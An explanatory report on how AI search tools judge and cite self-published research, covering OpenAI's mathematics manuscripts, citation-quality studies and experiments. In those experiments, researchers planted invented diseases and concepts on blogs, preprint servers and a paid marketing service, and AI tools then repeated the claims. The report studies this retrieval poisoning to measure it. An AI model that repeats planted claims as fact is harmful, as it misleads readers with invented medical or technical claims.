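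How much readers have to take on trust depends on the paper's field. A mathematics paper should contain everything needed to judge its proof, so a reader with enough skill and time can verify it without trusting the author. Readers can't observe a clinical trial from the paper, so even a perfect report of a trial in 60 adults requires them to trust that those adults existed and took their capsules.

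Finally, some claims **can be checked directly**, and this can matter more than everything else combined. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on open mathematical conjectures, the solution to some problems is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check. Most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement, and for those Epoch AI requires a formal proof that a computer can check step by step. It then matters very little whether a mathematician or an anonymous blogger submitted the proof.

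### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, written by an unreleased model and covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The release is a good test case because every manuscript had the same author, host and date, and none had been through a journal, so none of these factors can justify believing one manuscript more than another.

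A single sign error caused all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, so the three papers were not independent. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to one outdated citation. The count of three out of 722 covers only errors that somebody found within a day. It would be an excellent error rate if there were no others, but Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more.

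OpenAI had a track record, as its model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that this result has already inspired further work. But OpenAI also sells access to its models and benefits when they look impressive. In February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

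The number of attempts also matters. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems. If, for illustration, 1% of those attempts had produced a convincing but wrong proof, about 40 of the 372 results, or one in nine, would be wrong. Readers can make this estimate only because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts.

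The best evidence came from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can verify every result. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence for Lean, because the three withdrawals came from one sign error, which had a 55% chance of landing in a paper without code even if errors had nothing to do with Lean. The step-by-step checking is a better reason to trust Lean.

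Even so, the presence of Lean code doesn't necessarily mean that a computer has checked a paper's main result. Xena recommends asking first whether the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. Its example is two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but allow the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper solves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, so a search tool that saw "Lean" in a snippet and treated the paper as verified would be making its own mistake.

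Someone also has to run the code. This is usually easy, but when Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to run it and had to borrow a 96-core machine from Anthropic.

Two results from the release show how much manuscripts of the same type can differ in credibility. In one, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the statement and the claim, and that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. Suppose a result this surprising had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 of being true, and a false theorem had a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing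 such a check. Passing would raise the probability that the result is true to 99%, even without journal review.

The other result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relied on two other new papers from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote four days later. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 73% chance. As the sign error showed, one flaw can also invalidate several papers at once.

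### Fixed rankings and case-by-case weighing

A designer of an AI search tool could skip most of this and use a fixed ranking, with journal articles at the top, then preprints, then repository deposits and blogs. The alternative is to estimate a ratio for each document from whatever is known about it. ("Giving retrieved documents credibility scores" covers algorithms that attempt this.)

One argument for a ranking is that looking up a domain takes almost no time, whereas reading a paper, opening its data and looking for replications could take longer than the user is willing to wait. A ranking also treats the same paper the same way however the user words the question, and outsiders can test whether the tool follows its rule. If the rule turns out to be too harsh on preprints, the designer can change one number.

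The risk of manipulation may be the best reason for a search tool to ignore a paper's own text when ranking it. An author controls everything in a document, including hidden instructions and confident claims of rigour. If the text never affects the ranking, nothing in it can manipulate the tool. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) make a respectable argument for similar restraint in law in their article *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*. A search tool that can't reliably tell good methods from bad might likewise do better to defer to people who can.

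But people can manipulate a ranking by manipulating the labels it uses, such as "peer-reviewed". Retraction Watch reported that a biology journal has pulled more than 100 articles because of manipulated peer review. Until then, a ranking that favors peer-reviewed work would have put them all above an honest preprint. A high citation count doesn't guarantee reliability either. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a paper in a Springer Nature journal that collected hundreds of citations before the publisher retracted it.

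A ranking of source types also discards too much information. It would give all 722 OpenAI manuscripts the same weight, including the three withdrawn ones until someone updated the list. If that weight were a ratio of 3, the zeta function result would get a probability of 0.3%, when the evidence supports about 99%. The most useful scrutiny of the release appeared within weeks on a blog and a small research website, which the ranking would put near the bottom. The ranking also can't show when ten pages are copies of one.

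Case-by-case weighing is right in principle, but a careless version could easily do worse than a ranking. A sensible compromise is to let the type of source set the starting ratio and to move away from it only for evidence that is hard to fake. Such evidence includes a retraction notice on the publisher's site, a replication by another team or a proof that compiles, but not a claim in the abstract that the work was "rigorously validated".

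The tool can also reserve checks for cases where they could change the answer. A good answer would be the same whether the magnesium preprint gets a weight of 27% or 43%: one small unreviewed trial found a benefit, and a larger reviewed trial in a different group of people did not. Finding out who funded the preprint would barely change that answer. The check would be worth an extra minute if the user were thinking of replacing a prescribed sleeping pill with magnesium.

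## Which sources AI search tools cite

Outside researchers can see which sources an AI search tool cites, but not how it evaluates them. Large studies of these citations have found that the tools cite blogs and company websites far more often than research papers. It is much less clear how many self-published papers they cite, because the largest of these studies has no category for preprints.

### How CiteTrace scores a citation

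The most detailed evidence comes from CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo and colleagues built from 11,200 questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities, including medicine, law, personal finance, pets and programming. All 28 cover subjects where a good answer requires expertise, companies have something to sell, and a mistake could lose the reader money or cause worse harm. The researchers left out subjects such as mathematics, where they saw little room for commercial bias, so the failure rates may be higher than for everyday searches.

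Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, researchers sent the title of every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They instructed each model to search and to answer accurately and comprehensively, without specifying which kinds of source to prefer. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. After trying to download every cited page, the researchers had 761,495 citations they could score.

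Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

**Alignment** measures how well a page's purpose matches what the user wants. If someone asks for a fact, a page meant to inform scores 5 and a page meant to sell something scores 1, even if it states the fact correctly.

**Suitability** comes from a grid. A language model assigns the page to one of ten domains and one of six source types, and the grid lists a score for each combination. Seo and colleagues chose the 60 values themselves. They then asked 100 specialists, ten per domain, to rate the combinations independently, and no average rating was two or more points away from the chosen value. Four of the ten rows look like this:

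| Domain of the page | Official body | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The domain is the subject of the cited page, not of the question. A recipe blog with magnesium-rich dinners could therefore score 4 as a source on insomnia, because blogs suit cooking.

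**Fidelity** is the scale described earlier for how well the page supports the citing sentence, from 5 (supported) to 1 (fabricated).

### What the ten models cited

| | All ten models | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs and social media | 29.2% | 5.3% | 31.8% |
| Companies | 21.1% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| Official bodies | 17.5% | 41.8% | 12.8% |
| Wikis and forums | 13.5% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
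| News | 9.9% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Research | 8.8% | 17.6% | 9.5% |
| *Judged unsuitable* | 27.1% | 8.0% | 30.1% |
| *Judged unfaithful* | 30.6% | 42.3% | 12.3% |

Half of all citations were to blogs, social media and companies, and only about one in eleven was to a research paper. Alignment had a failure rate of just 5.1%, mostly because nearly three quarters of the cited pages were meant to inform.

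The share of unsuitable citations was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for the rest. The difference is partly due to how the researchers designed the grid, since a blog always fails in those three domains and never fails on everyday life. Most failures were mild, with about four fifths of the unsuitable citations scoring 2 rather than 1.

GPT-5 drew heavily on official bodies but often attached claims to pages that, according to the judge, didn't contain them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was faithful to its sources but cited many more blogs. Seo and colleagues found a similar trade-off across the ten models, none of which did well on both measures.

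In one example, GPT-5 was asked in what sense 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. It answered that about 99.4% did not die, and cited an archived page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The citation scored 5 for suitability but only 1 for fidelity, because the 99.4% figure isn't on the page. The page does estimate 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which gives a survival rate of 99.4%. GPT-5 should have shown this calculation, but "fabricated" is a harsh label for correct arithmetic. GPT-5's 42.3% is therefore not the share of its cited claims that were false.

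When asked about exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku cited a fitness app's blog for the warning that people may feel dizzy or faint. The citation scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability.

The example also suggests a possible flaw in the comparison. For Anthropic's models, the researchers took the citing sentence from a field called "cited_text", which in Anthropic's citations contains a short extract from the source. The judge may therefore have compared each page with a quotation from the same page. The supposed sentence from Claude Haiku's answer does match the fitness blog almost word for word. If this happened throughout, Claude's low rate of unfaithful citations is very weak evidence about its answers. The trade-off still appears among the other eight models, but the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku is reliable only for suitability.

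The method for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity may err in the other direction. The researchers took the two sentences before each citation marker, and one of them could be based on a different source.

### From failed citations to affected answers

One bad citation is enough to mislead a reader, so it matters how the failures are spread over the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fidelity failure rate of 13.1% and an average of 12.7 citations per answer. If failures were independent, the chance of an answer having none would be

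0.869^12.7 ≈ 0.17

so about 83% of answers would contain at least one unfaithful citation. The observed figure was 62.9%. Failures therefore seem to cluster, with several in some answers and none in others. Part of the gap could have a duller explanation, which is that the number of citations varies, and answers with only a few of them pull the figure down.

Unsuitable citations probably cluster in certain answers. If failures were independent, Claude Sonnet's failure rate of 31.7% would affect 99% of answers, but only 70.6% had an unsuitable citation. Clustering makes sense because an answer tends to stay within one subject. Most pages cited for a medical question will be medical, and every blog among them fails, while no blog cited for a cooking question does.

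Because poor citations tend to cluster in the same answer, a reader who checks one and finds it poor has some reason to distrust the others.

The share of answers with at least one of the three kinds of failure ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because an answer with 11 good citations and one bad one counts as affected. But the share of unsuitable sources also rose with the number of citations, from 22.4% in answers with up to five to 31.7% in answers with 20 or more. This is a problem because people tend to trust an answer more when it has more citations.

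A correct answer can come with bad citations. When asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models correctly replied that ordinary supplements contain very little. But the judge found that every citation from GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and most from Perplexity's two models, were unfaithful.

### How much depends on the provider

Seo and colleagues report that the provider explains between 88% and 96% of the variance in citation quality among the ten models. The differences among models are small compared with those between individual citations. The choice of model accounts for only about 4% of the variation in suitability across citations, and the provider accounts for 96% of that 4%. For fidelity, the choice of model accounts for about 9% of the variation.

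The choice of provider can still matter to someone who reads many answers. Unsuitable sources made up 11.7% of the citations from OpenAI's models and 31.4% of those from Google's.

The researchers attribute most of these differences to the providers' search systems, and some of their results support this. Perplexity's reasoning model had far fewer unfaithful citations than its standard model (18.0% against 34.1%) but cited about as many unsuitable sources. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use its sources without helping it find better ones. Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku also had similar rates of unsuitable sources.

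But besides sharing a search system, models from the same company may have had similar training in what to search for, which pages to open and which to cite. GPT-5 mini used the same search tool as GPT-5, but its rate of unsuitable citations was 14.3%, nearly twice GPT-5's, so the model can make a difference. Seo and colleagues accept that their data can't separate the effects of retrieval from those of writing the answer. Separating them would require testing one model with several search tools.

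### Missing pages and a single judge

The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses. They failed to retrieve 67.9% of addresses at forums and question-and-answer sites and 55.0% at blogs and social media, often because the sites block automated visitors. They also failed to retrieve 37.0% at academic sites and 19.6% at news sites.

Seo and colleagues argue that their failure rates are lower bounds, because many of the missing pages are types that tend to score badly. This is plausible for medicine but not for programming, where forums score 5. PDF and Office files also made up about a quarter of the failed addresses, and many of these were research papers and official reports. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that leaving these files out makes the cited sources look less suitable overall than they are. The true rate of unsuitable citations could therefore be higher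 or lower than 27.1%.

The loss of PDFs matters particularly for self-published research, since preprints and repository deposits are often PDFs. If a model linked to the magnesium preprint's PDF, the link probably didn't affect its score. The software also kept at most 50,000 characters of each page the researchers retrieved, so the judge could have called a claim fabricated when its support came later in a long paper.

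GPT-4o mini did all the judging. Three people checked 200 examples of each task, and the model's judgments matched the majority's on 90.5% of fidelity scores and 83% of source types. This agreement is respectable, but a 17% error rate on source types is large next to a research share of 8.8%. Seo and colleagues put more weight on comparisons between models than on the absolute figures.

### Where the grid puts a preprint

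The grid doesn't reliably separate preprints from reviewed papers. The judge has to choose one of six types, but its instructions exclude preprints from the research type and don't specify another type for them.

For the imaginary magnesium preprint, the result could be almost anything:

- If the judge focused on the university or nonprofit organisation behind the server, it could choose "official body", for a score of 5.
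- If it treated the server as a "non-accredited organization", the preprint would belong with the companies and score 2.
- If it focused on the individual authors, it could choose "blog", for a score of 1.
- If it overlooked the exclusion, the preprint would count as research and score 5, the same as the journal article.

The published totals don't show which of these happened most often. The released dataset includes the cited URLs, so another team could find out by searching them for preprint servers' domains.

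Other self-published work would get a clear score that is sometimes clearly wrong. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are company publications, and the study counts mathematics as science, so they would all score 2 and fail. That includes the result on the zeta function, which a computer has checked line by line. A reviewed paper, by contrast, would keep its 5 even after a retraction. ("Checking a paper's status and content" covers how often models cite retracted papers.)

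### Page quality in SourceBench

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, rated the cited page itself, whatever its type. They collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems that had each received the same 100 questions. The systems were eight language models, ordinary Google Search, and three AI search services for developers: Exa, Tavily and Gensee. A model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria:

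- relevance to the question
- factual accuracy, with the top score for claims that cite primary sources
- neutrality
- freshness
- whether a named author with credentials stands behind the page
- whether the page reveals who owns and funds it
- the reputation of the domain
- a clear layout without intrusive advertising

The overall score is a weighted average out of 100, in which relevance, accuracy and neutrality each count one and a half times as much as the others.

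| System | Overall | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Domain reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.99 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
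| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 |

GPT-5 also had the most suitable sources in CiteTrace. This agreement makes its lead more convincing because the two studies used different questions, judges and definitions of quality. GPT-5 did no better than Google on relevance, so its lead came from the other criteria.

The order below the top two is much less certain. The other ten systems are within four points of one another, or less than 0.2 on the five-point scale. On 45 pages that two graduate students also graded, the judge's average error ranged from 0.37 points for accuracy to 0.91 for freshness. Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent preference for famous domains would not. The researchers also used those 45 pages to tune the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. Yiying Zhang, a co-author, is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee, which came third.

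Jin and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment that CiteTrace lacks. They tested two DeepSeek models, one with reasoning and one without, using both the Tavily and Gensee search tools. The choice of tool made a large difference to the model without reasoning, which scored 70.1 with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee, but little difference to the reasoning model, which scored 75.8 with Tavily and 74.1 with Gensee. These scores seem to be on a different scale from the main ranking.

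A possible explanation comes from a question about laptops, for which Tavily returned pages that each covered only one of the buyer's requirements. The simpler model accepted these pages, whereas the reasoning model searched again for the missing requirements. This suggests that the search system alone doesn't determine which sources a model cites, although the experiment is small and involves only one family of models.

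The study provides little evidence on whether better sources lead to better answers, because it compared only nine systems. Systems whose sources scored higher for accuracy tended to answer more factual questions correctly, while those whose sources had more accountable authors tended to do slightly worse.

SourceBench would miss most of the differences between the imaginary documents on magnesium. The preprint has named authors with university affiliations, a neutral tone, plenty of references, a well-known host and no advertising. It could score as well as the journal article on every criterion, or better if the journal's website has pop-ups. None of the criteria covers peer review, sample size or whether the conclusions follow from the data. The re-analysis in the repository would benefit from the repository's reputation, and the blog would lose points for its obscure domain even if the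 engineer had prepared the dummy capsules carefully.

### The choice of questions

An AI search tool's ranking can change with the questions it is asked. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity's sources were the most credible of the four. But in SourceBench, Perplexity came tenth out of 12, and in CiteTrace about 30% of its citations were unsuitable.

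These results can all be right. A tool may cite reliable sources about vaccines but poor ones about laptops, and a measure of credibility that focuses on misinformation would not penalise a harmless company blog. But no single one of these rankings is a good enough basis for choosing a tool for reading about unreviewed research.

### Comparison with ordinary web search

Blaming AI search tools for citing blogs would be unfair if ordinary search engines list just as many. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's ordinary search with five AI search systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, using 4,706 queries about general knowledge, politics, products, science and recent news.

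On average, 53% of the domains that Google's AI Overviews drew on were missing from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. People rarely look past the first ten results, so AI search can show them pages they would otherwise be unlikely to find. This could help a supplement shop as much as a good preprint.

The AI systems' sources were slightly less popular. Of the domains in Google's ordinary results, 38% were among the 1,000 most visited websites, compared with 34% for AI Overviews and 35% for GPT-4o with a search tool. But popularity is a poor measure of credibility, especially for self-published research. The repository that holds the re-analysis of magnesium trials could be very popular, while an excellent specialist journal could have few visitors.

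Google's AI products may also cite institutions less often than ordinary Google Search does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Smith, 2026) found that ordinary Google results were significantly more likely to come from popular websites or from government and education than the sources cited by AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. SourceBench similarly found that Gemini's sources had less reputable domains than Google Search's. But GPT-5's sources had more reputable domains than Google Search's, so the pattern doesn't hold for AI search in general.

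Smith also found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though Google has access to their content. A preprint server that blocked the crawler might therefore be cited less for reasons unrelated to its papers. Blocking could also lower the average quality of the sources left to cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos point to research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation do.

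All of these studies describe results from a particular time, and those results can change quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% in ordinary search. Answers to questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" changed in up to 27% of cases after five minutes. Someone who asks about magnesium twice, two months apart, could easily get an answer that cites the preprint the first time but not the second.

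### AI-written pages among the citations

AI search tools can also cite AI-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, using the tools' public web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could read 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16% of the pages they could read.

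Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). ChatGPT's true rate must be somewhat higher, because its 7.3% is a share of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers couldn't read.

The overall figure is probably too low as well. Pangram didn't flag any of 200 sampled texts that people wrote before ChatGPT's release, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If it missed the same share everywhere, the true figure would be about 23%. This is a rough estimate, since research papers and government pages may be easier or harder to classify than news, and people may have written some of the 105 articles.

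Some of the flagged pages came from sites that summarise other people's work. The tools cited 28 pages from factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", and Pangram flagged all 28. If an AI search tool cited both the magnesium preprint and such a site's summary of it, the reader would see two sources for the result of one trial.

Pangram also flagged some reviewed papers. It flagged 44 of the 1,078 pages (about 4%) from PubMed Central, the archive of journal articles.

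The audit also gives a rough idea of which hosts the tools cite most often. Wikipedia received the most citations, followed by PubMed Central. No preprint server made the top 25, but ResearchGate, where researchers can upload their own papers, did. Preprints could still be cited fairly often, because about three quarters of all citations went to domains outside the top 25.

Allaham and Diakopoulos classified PubMed Central and PubMed as "government" because US government agencies run them, so that category includes a good deal of research. The two sites received nearly half of the citations to government sites in the top 25. Counting them as research would roughly double the research share of that list, from about 15% to 30%. Any study that sorts sources by domain could similarly confuse a source's host with its author, especially when the host is a repository.

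For self-published research, the audit's main problem is that AI authorship is a weak sign of quality. A careful researcher might use AI to write up a real trial in a second language, and Pangram could flag the result. It should also flag all of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, including those with computer-checked proofs. But if the engineer had made up all 90 nights of data and written the blog post without AI, Pangram would probably not flag it.

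## Invented research that AI search tools repeated

The citation studies can't show how well AI search tools detect false research, because nobody knows which of the cited claims are false. Other researchers have avoided this problem by publishing pages about a disease, product or scientific concept they invented, then asking the tools about it.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led a team that invented bixonimania, an eye condition that screens supposedly cause. The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

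Both papers had DOIs, but they contained obvious signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates to "lying loser". The acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up". ThePrint adds that the author's university doesn't exist and that the study's patients were "fifty made-up individuals".

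People usually tell this as a story about preprints. ThePrint, for example, describes the two papers and then has the chatbots treating the disease as real "within weeks, by mid-April 2024". The dates in Chris Stokel-Walker's report for Nature don't fit that order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 15, 2024 | Two posts about bixonimania appear on Medium |
| April 13, 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe the disease as real |
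| April 26, 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| May 6, 2024 | The second preprint appears |

The first answers came 13 days before the first preprint, so they can't have been based on either paper. The two blog posts are the most likely source. Gemini attributed bixonimania to excessive exposure to blue light, which would be a strange guess from the name alone, since "-mania" suggests a psychiatric condition. The tools probably found the posts by searching, because a new page is unlikely to enter a model's training data and the model be released within four weeks.

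Osmanovic Thunström has called preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" and said she was surprised by how seriously the models took them. The preprints may well have influenced later answers. But if two blog posts were enough in April, the invented claims didn't have to be presented as a scientific paper for AI tools to repeat them.

The invented research also fooled some scientists. Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal, published and later retracted an article that cited one of the preprints. The article's authors presumably hadn't read the preprint properly, because anyone who did would have seen that it was a joke. The reviewers didn't catch the problem either. Until the retraction, a search tool looking for peer-reviewed support for bixonimania could have found this article.

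The tools still gave mixed answers in early 2026. The preprint server has since removed both papers, and bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page. Because the hoax has been widely covered, a correct answer about bixonimania is now much weaker evidence that a tool would recognise the next invented disease.

### What the experiment can show without a control

The experiment establishes that popular AI tools can present an invented disease as real, and one clear case is enough for that. It can't show how often this happens or why, because the team had nothing to compare the answers with. Several comparisons would have helped:

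- A second invented disease that nobody had written about would show how often the tools make up an illness to fit a name. Copilot's remark that bixonimania was "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" contains nothing that it had to get from a web page.
- One disease described only in blog posts and another described only in preprints would show whether the format matters.
- The same preprint with and without its jokes would show whether the tools notice warnings. A model that received only a snippet may never have seen the sentence admitting that the paper was made up.
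- A real but obscure disease would show whether a sceptical tool is discerning or just doubts everything unfamiliar.

According to Smithsonian magazine, some of the answers about bixonimania were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that didn't mention the disease. This is more worrying than a bad answer to "What is bixonimania?", because the person asking had no reason to suspect a hoax.

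A parody article about mitochondria mentions "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars villain, alongside real medical conditions. The Decoder found that Google's AI Overview presented the syndrome as medical fact, while ChatGPT's search noted that it came from a parody. Perplexity didn't cite the article but discussed the psychology of Kylo Ren. A few answers are poor evidence about which tool is best, but ChatGPT's shows that a tool can sometimes recognize a parody.

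### A made-up concept in ten AI search tools

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment that tested ten AI search tools in April 2026. Four of them (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) belong mainly to the English-language web and the other six to the Chinese-language web.

The researchers invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which had supposedly reduced cavitation, the formation of bubbles, in fuel tanks by 94.7%. They credited this figure to a white paper from a nonexistent institute. Before publishing, they checked that none of the tools returned substantive information about the protocol. They then posted articles about it on nine public platforms and asked each tool five questions a day for a week. Because the web had contained nothing on the subject before, they could trace any citation or repetition of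 the 94.7% figure to their articles.

Eight of the ten tools, including all four English-language tools, cited the articles within seven days. The researchers had less success with posts about an invented ergonomic keyboard and with posts that added an invented statistic to the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them, after a tool's first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail, after a tool's first citation |
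|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages leave out tools that never cited the articles and, for the other tools, the days before they first did. If the experiment's 1,004 answers were split evenly among the topics, the tools cited the articles in about 39% of all answers on the protocol, 9% on the keyboard and 5% on the programmers.

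Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four English-web tools cited the concept, while other topics "mostly didn't land". That is accurate for those four tools in this test, where only Perplexity cited the articles on programmers and none of the four cited the ones on the keyboard. The pattern did not hold for most of the invented topics tested later. Liu and colleagues then tested ten more, including a snack shop, a TV show and a photography project, with three posts on each. At least three tools cited the posts on nine of the ten topics, and 32% of all 2,100 answers cited them.

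A citation doesn't mean that the tool accepted the claim. After Grok first cited the articles on the protocol, 94% of its answers cited them and 53% repeated an invented detail. Perplexity cited them in 37% of its answers but never repeated an invented detail. Repeating a detail doesn't show acceptance either, because an answer that mentioned the 94.7% figure to question it would also have counted as repeating it.

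### What separated success from failure

**Competing pages** seem to have made the tools much less likely to cite the invented research. The web already had many pages on the future of junior programmers, so the new articles were a small part of what a tool could find. In the second test, fewer tools cited the posts about products than those about other topics. Three tools cited the posts on an invented smart doorway latch, four cited those on a toy, and none cited those on a storage box, while between five and eight tools cited the posts on each of the seven other topics. This may be because questions about an invented product also bring up pages about real ones. The storage box posts may have failed for a different reason, as the tools seem to have misread the product's name. Liu and colleagues do not attribute the differences to competition alone, because the subject and the type of question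 changed along with it.

The platform hosting an article also mattered. The researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. They published one article from each pair on a platform the tools already cited often and the other on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform always appeared in the tools' answers first. On the less-cited platforms, the best result took 20 posts, and the worst was a self-hosted blog, where 40 posts went uncited for a week.

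Favouring certain sites offers little protection against falsehoods, because ordinary users can publish on many of them. On average, they could publish on eight of the ten domains that each tool cited most. Meanwhile, the engineer who tested magnesium for 90 nights could easily go unnoticed on a personal website, even with honest data.

The results also varied by tool. DeepSeek didn't cite articles on any of the three original topics or the ten later ones. Qwen didn't cite anything on the Cactus Gravity Protocol, but on the first day it cited the articles on the keyboard and the programmers. How a tool handles one invented topic therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle another.

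The number of articles had a less certain effect. Citations rose from 24 for a topic with one article to 128 for a topic with 20, but each number of articles belonged to a different topic, so some of the increase could be due to the topics. (The next section covers repetition.)

AI search tools can keep citing a false page after it has been deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, but four days later Doubao, one of the Chinese tools, was still citing the articles about the protocol. The bixonimania preprints could also have kept appearing in answers for a similar period after they were removed.

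In another test, the researchers paid a marketing service $14 to publicise "PedoSAT", an imaging technique that doesn't exist. Within an hour of the last post, Doubao cited one of the service's articles and repeated invented details from it. This test involved one purchase and one tool, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

### False claims in clinical language

A model might be more likely to treat a false page as true if the page has a professional format. Omar and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 language models in The Lancet Digital Health. They used 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes the three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted,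 discussions from social media and public forums, and 300 simulated cases that physicians had validated.

The models accepted the false claim in about 46% of the discharge notes but only 9% of the social media posts, and in about 32% of all the material. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference to how authoritative the source seems. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes the study as documenting "clinical language shielding", in which medical terminology makes a false claim seem credible.

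This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of format because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Many health myths on social media are old, and the models had probably seen them debunked during training. They had not seen this for the false recommendations, which researchers had just inserted into the discharge notes. To measure the effect of format, researchers would have to present the same claims both as clinical notes and as social media posts.

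The setting also differs from web search because the models received the text in the prompt and didn't choose it from a set of results. A doctor who pastes in a discharge note usually wants help with it, so some trust in the note is reasonable, but a preprint that a search tool happens to find deserves less.

The researchers also presented each claim once neutrally and ten times with a logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning or a slippery slope, using a different one each time. Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim or had no clear effect, which suggests that the models don't accept a claim just because someone argues for it.

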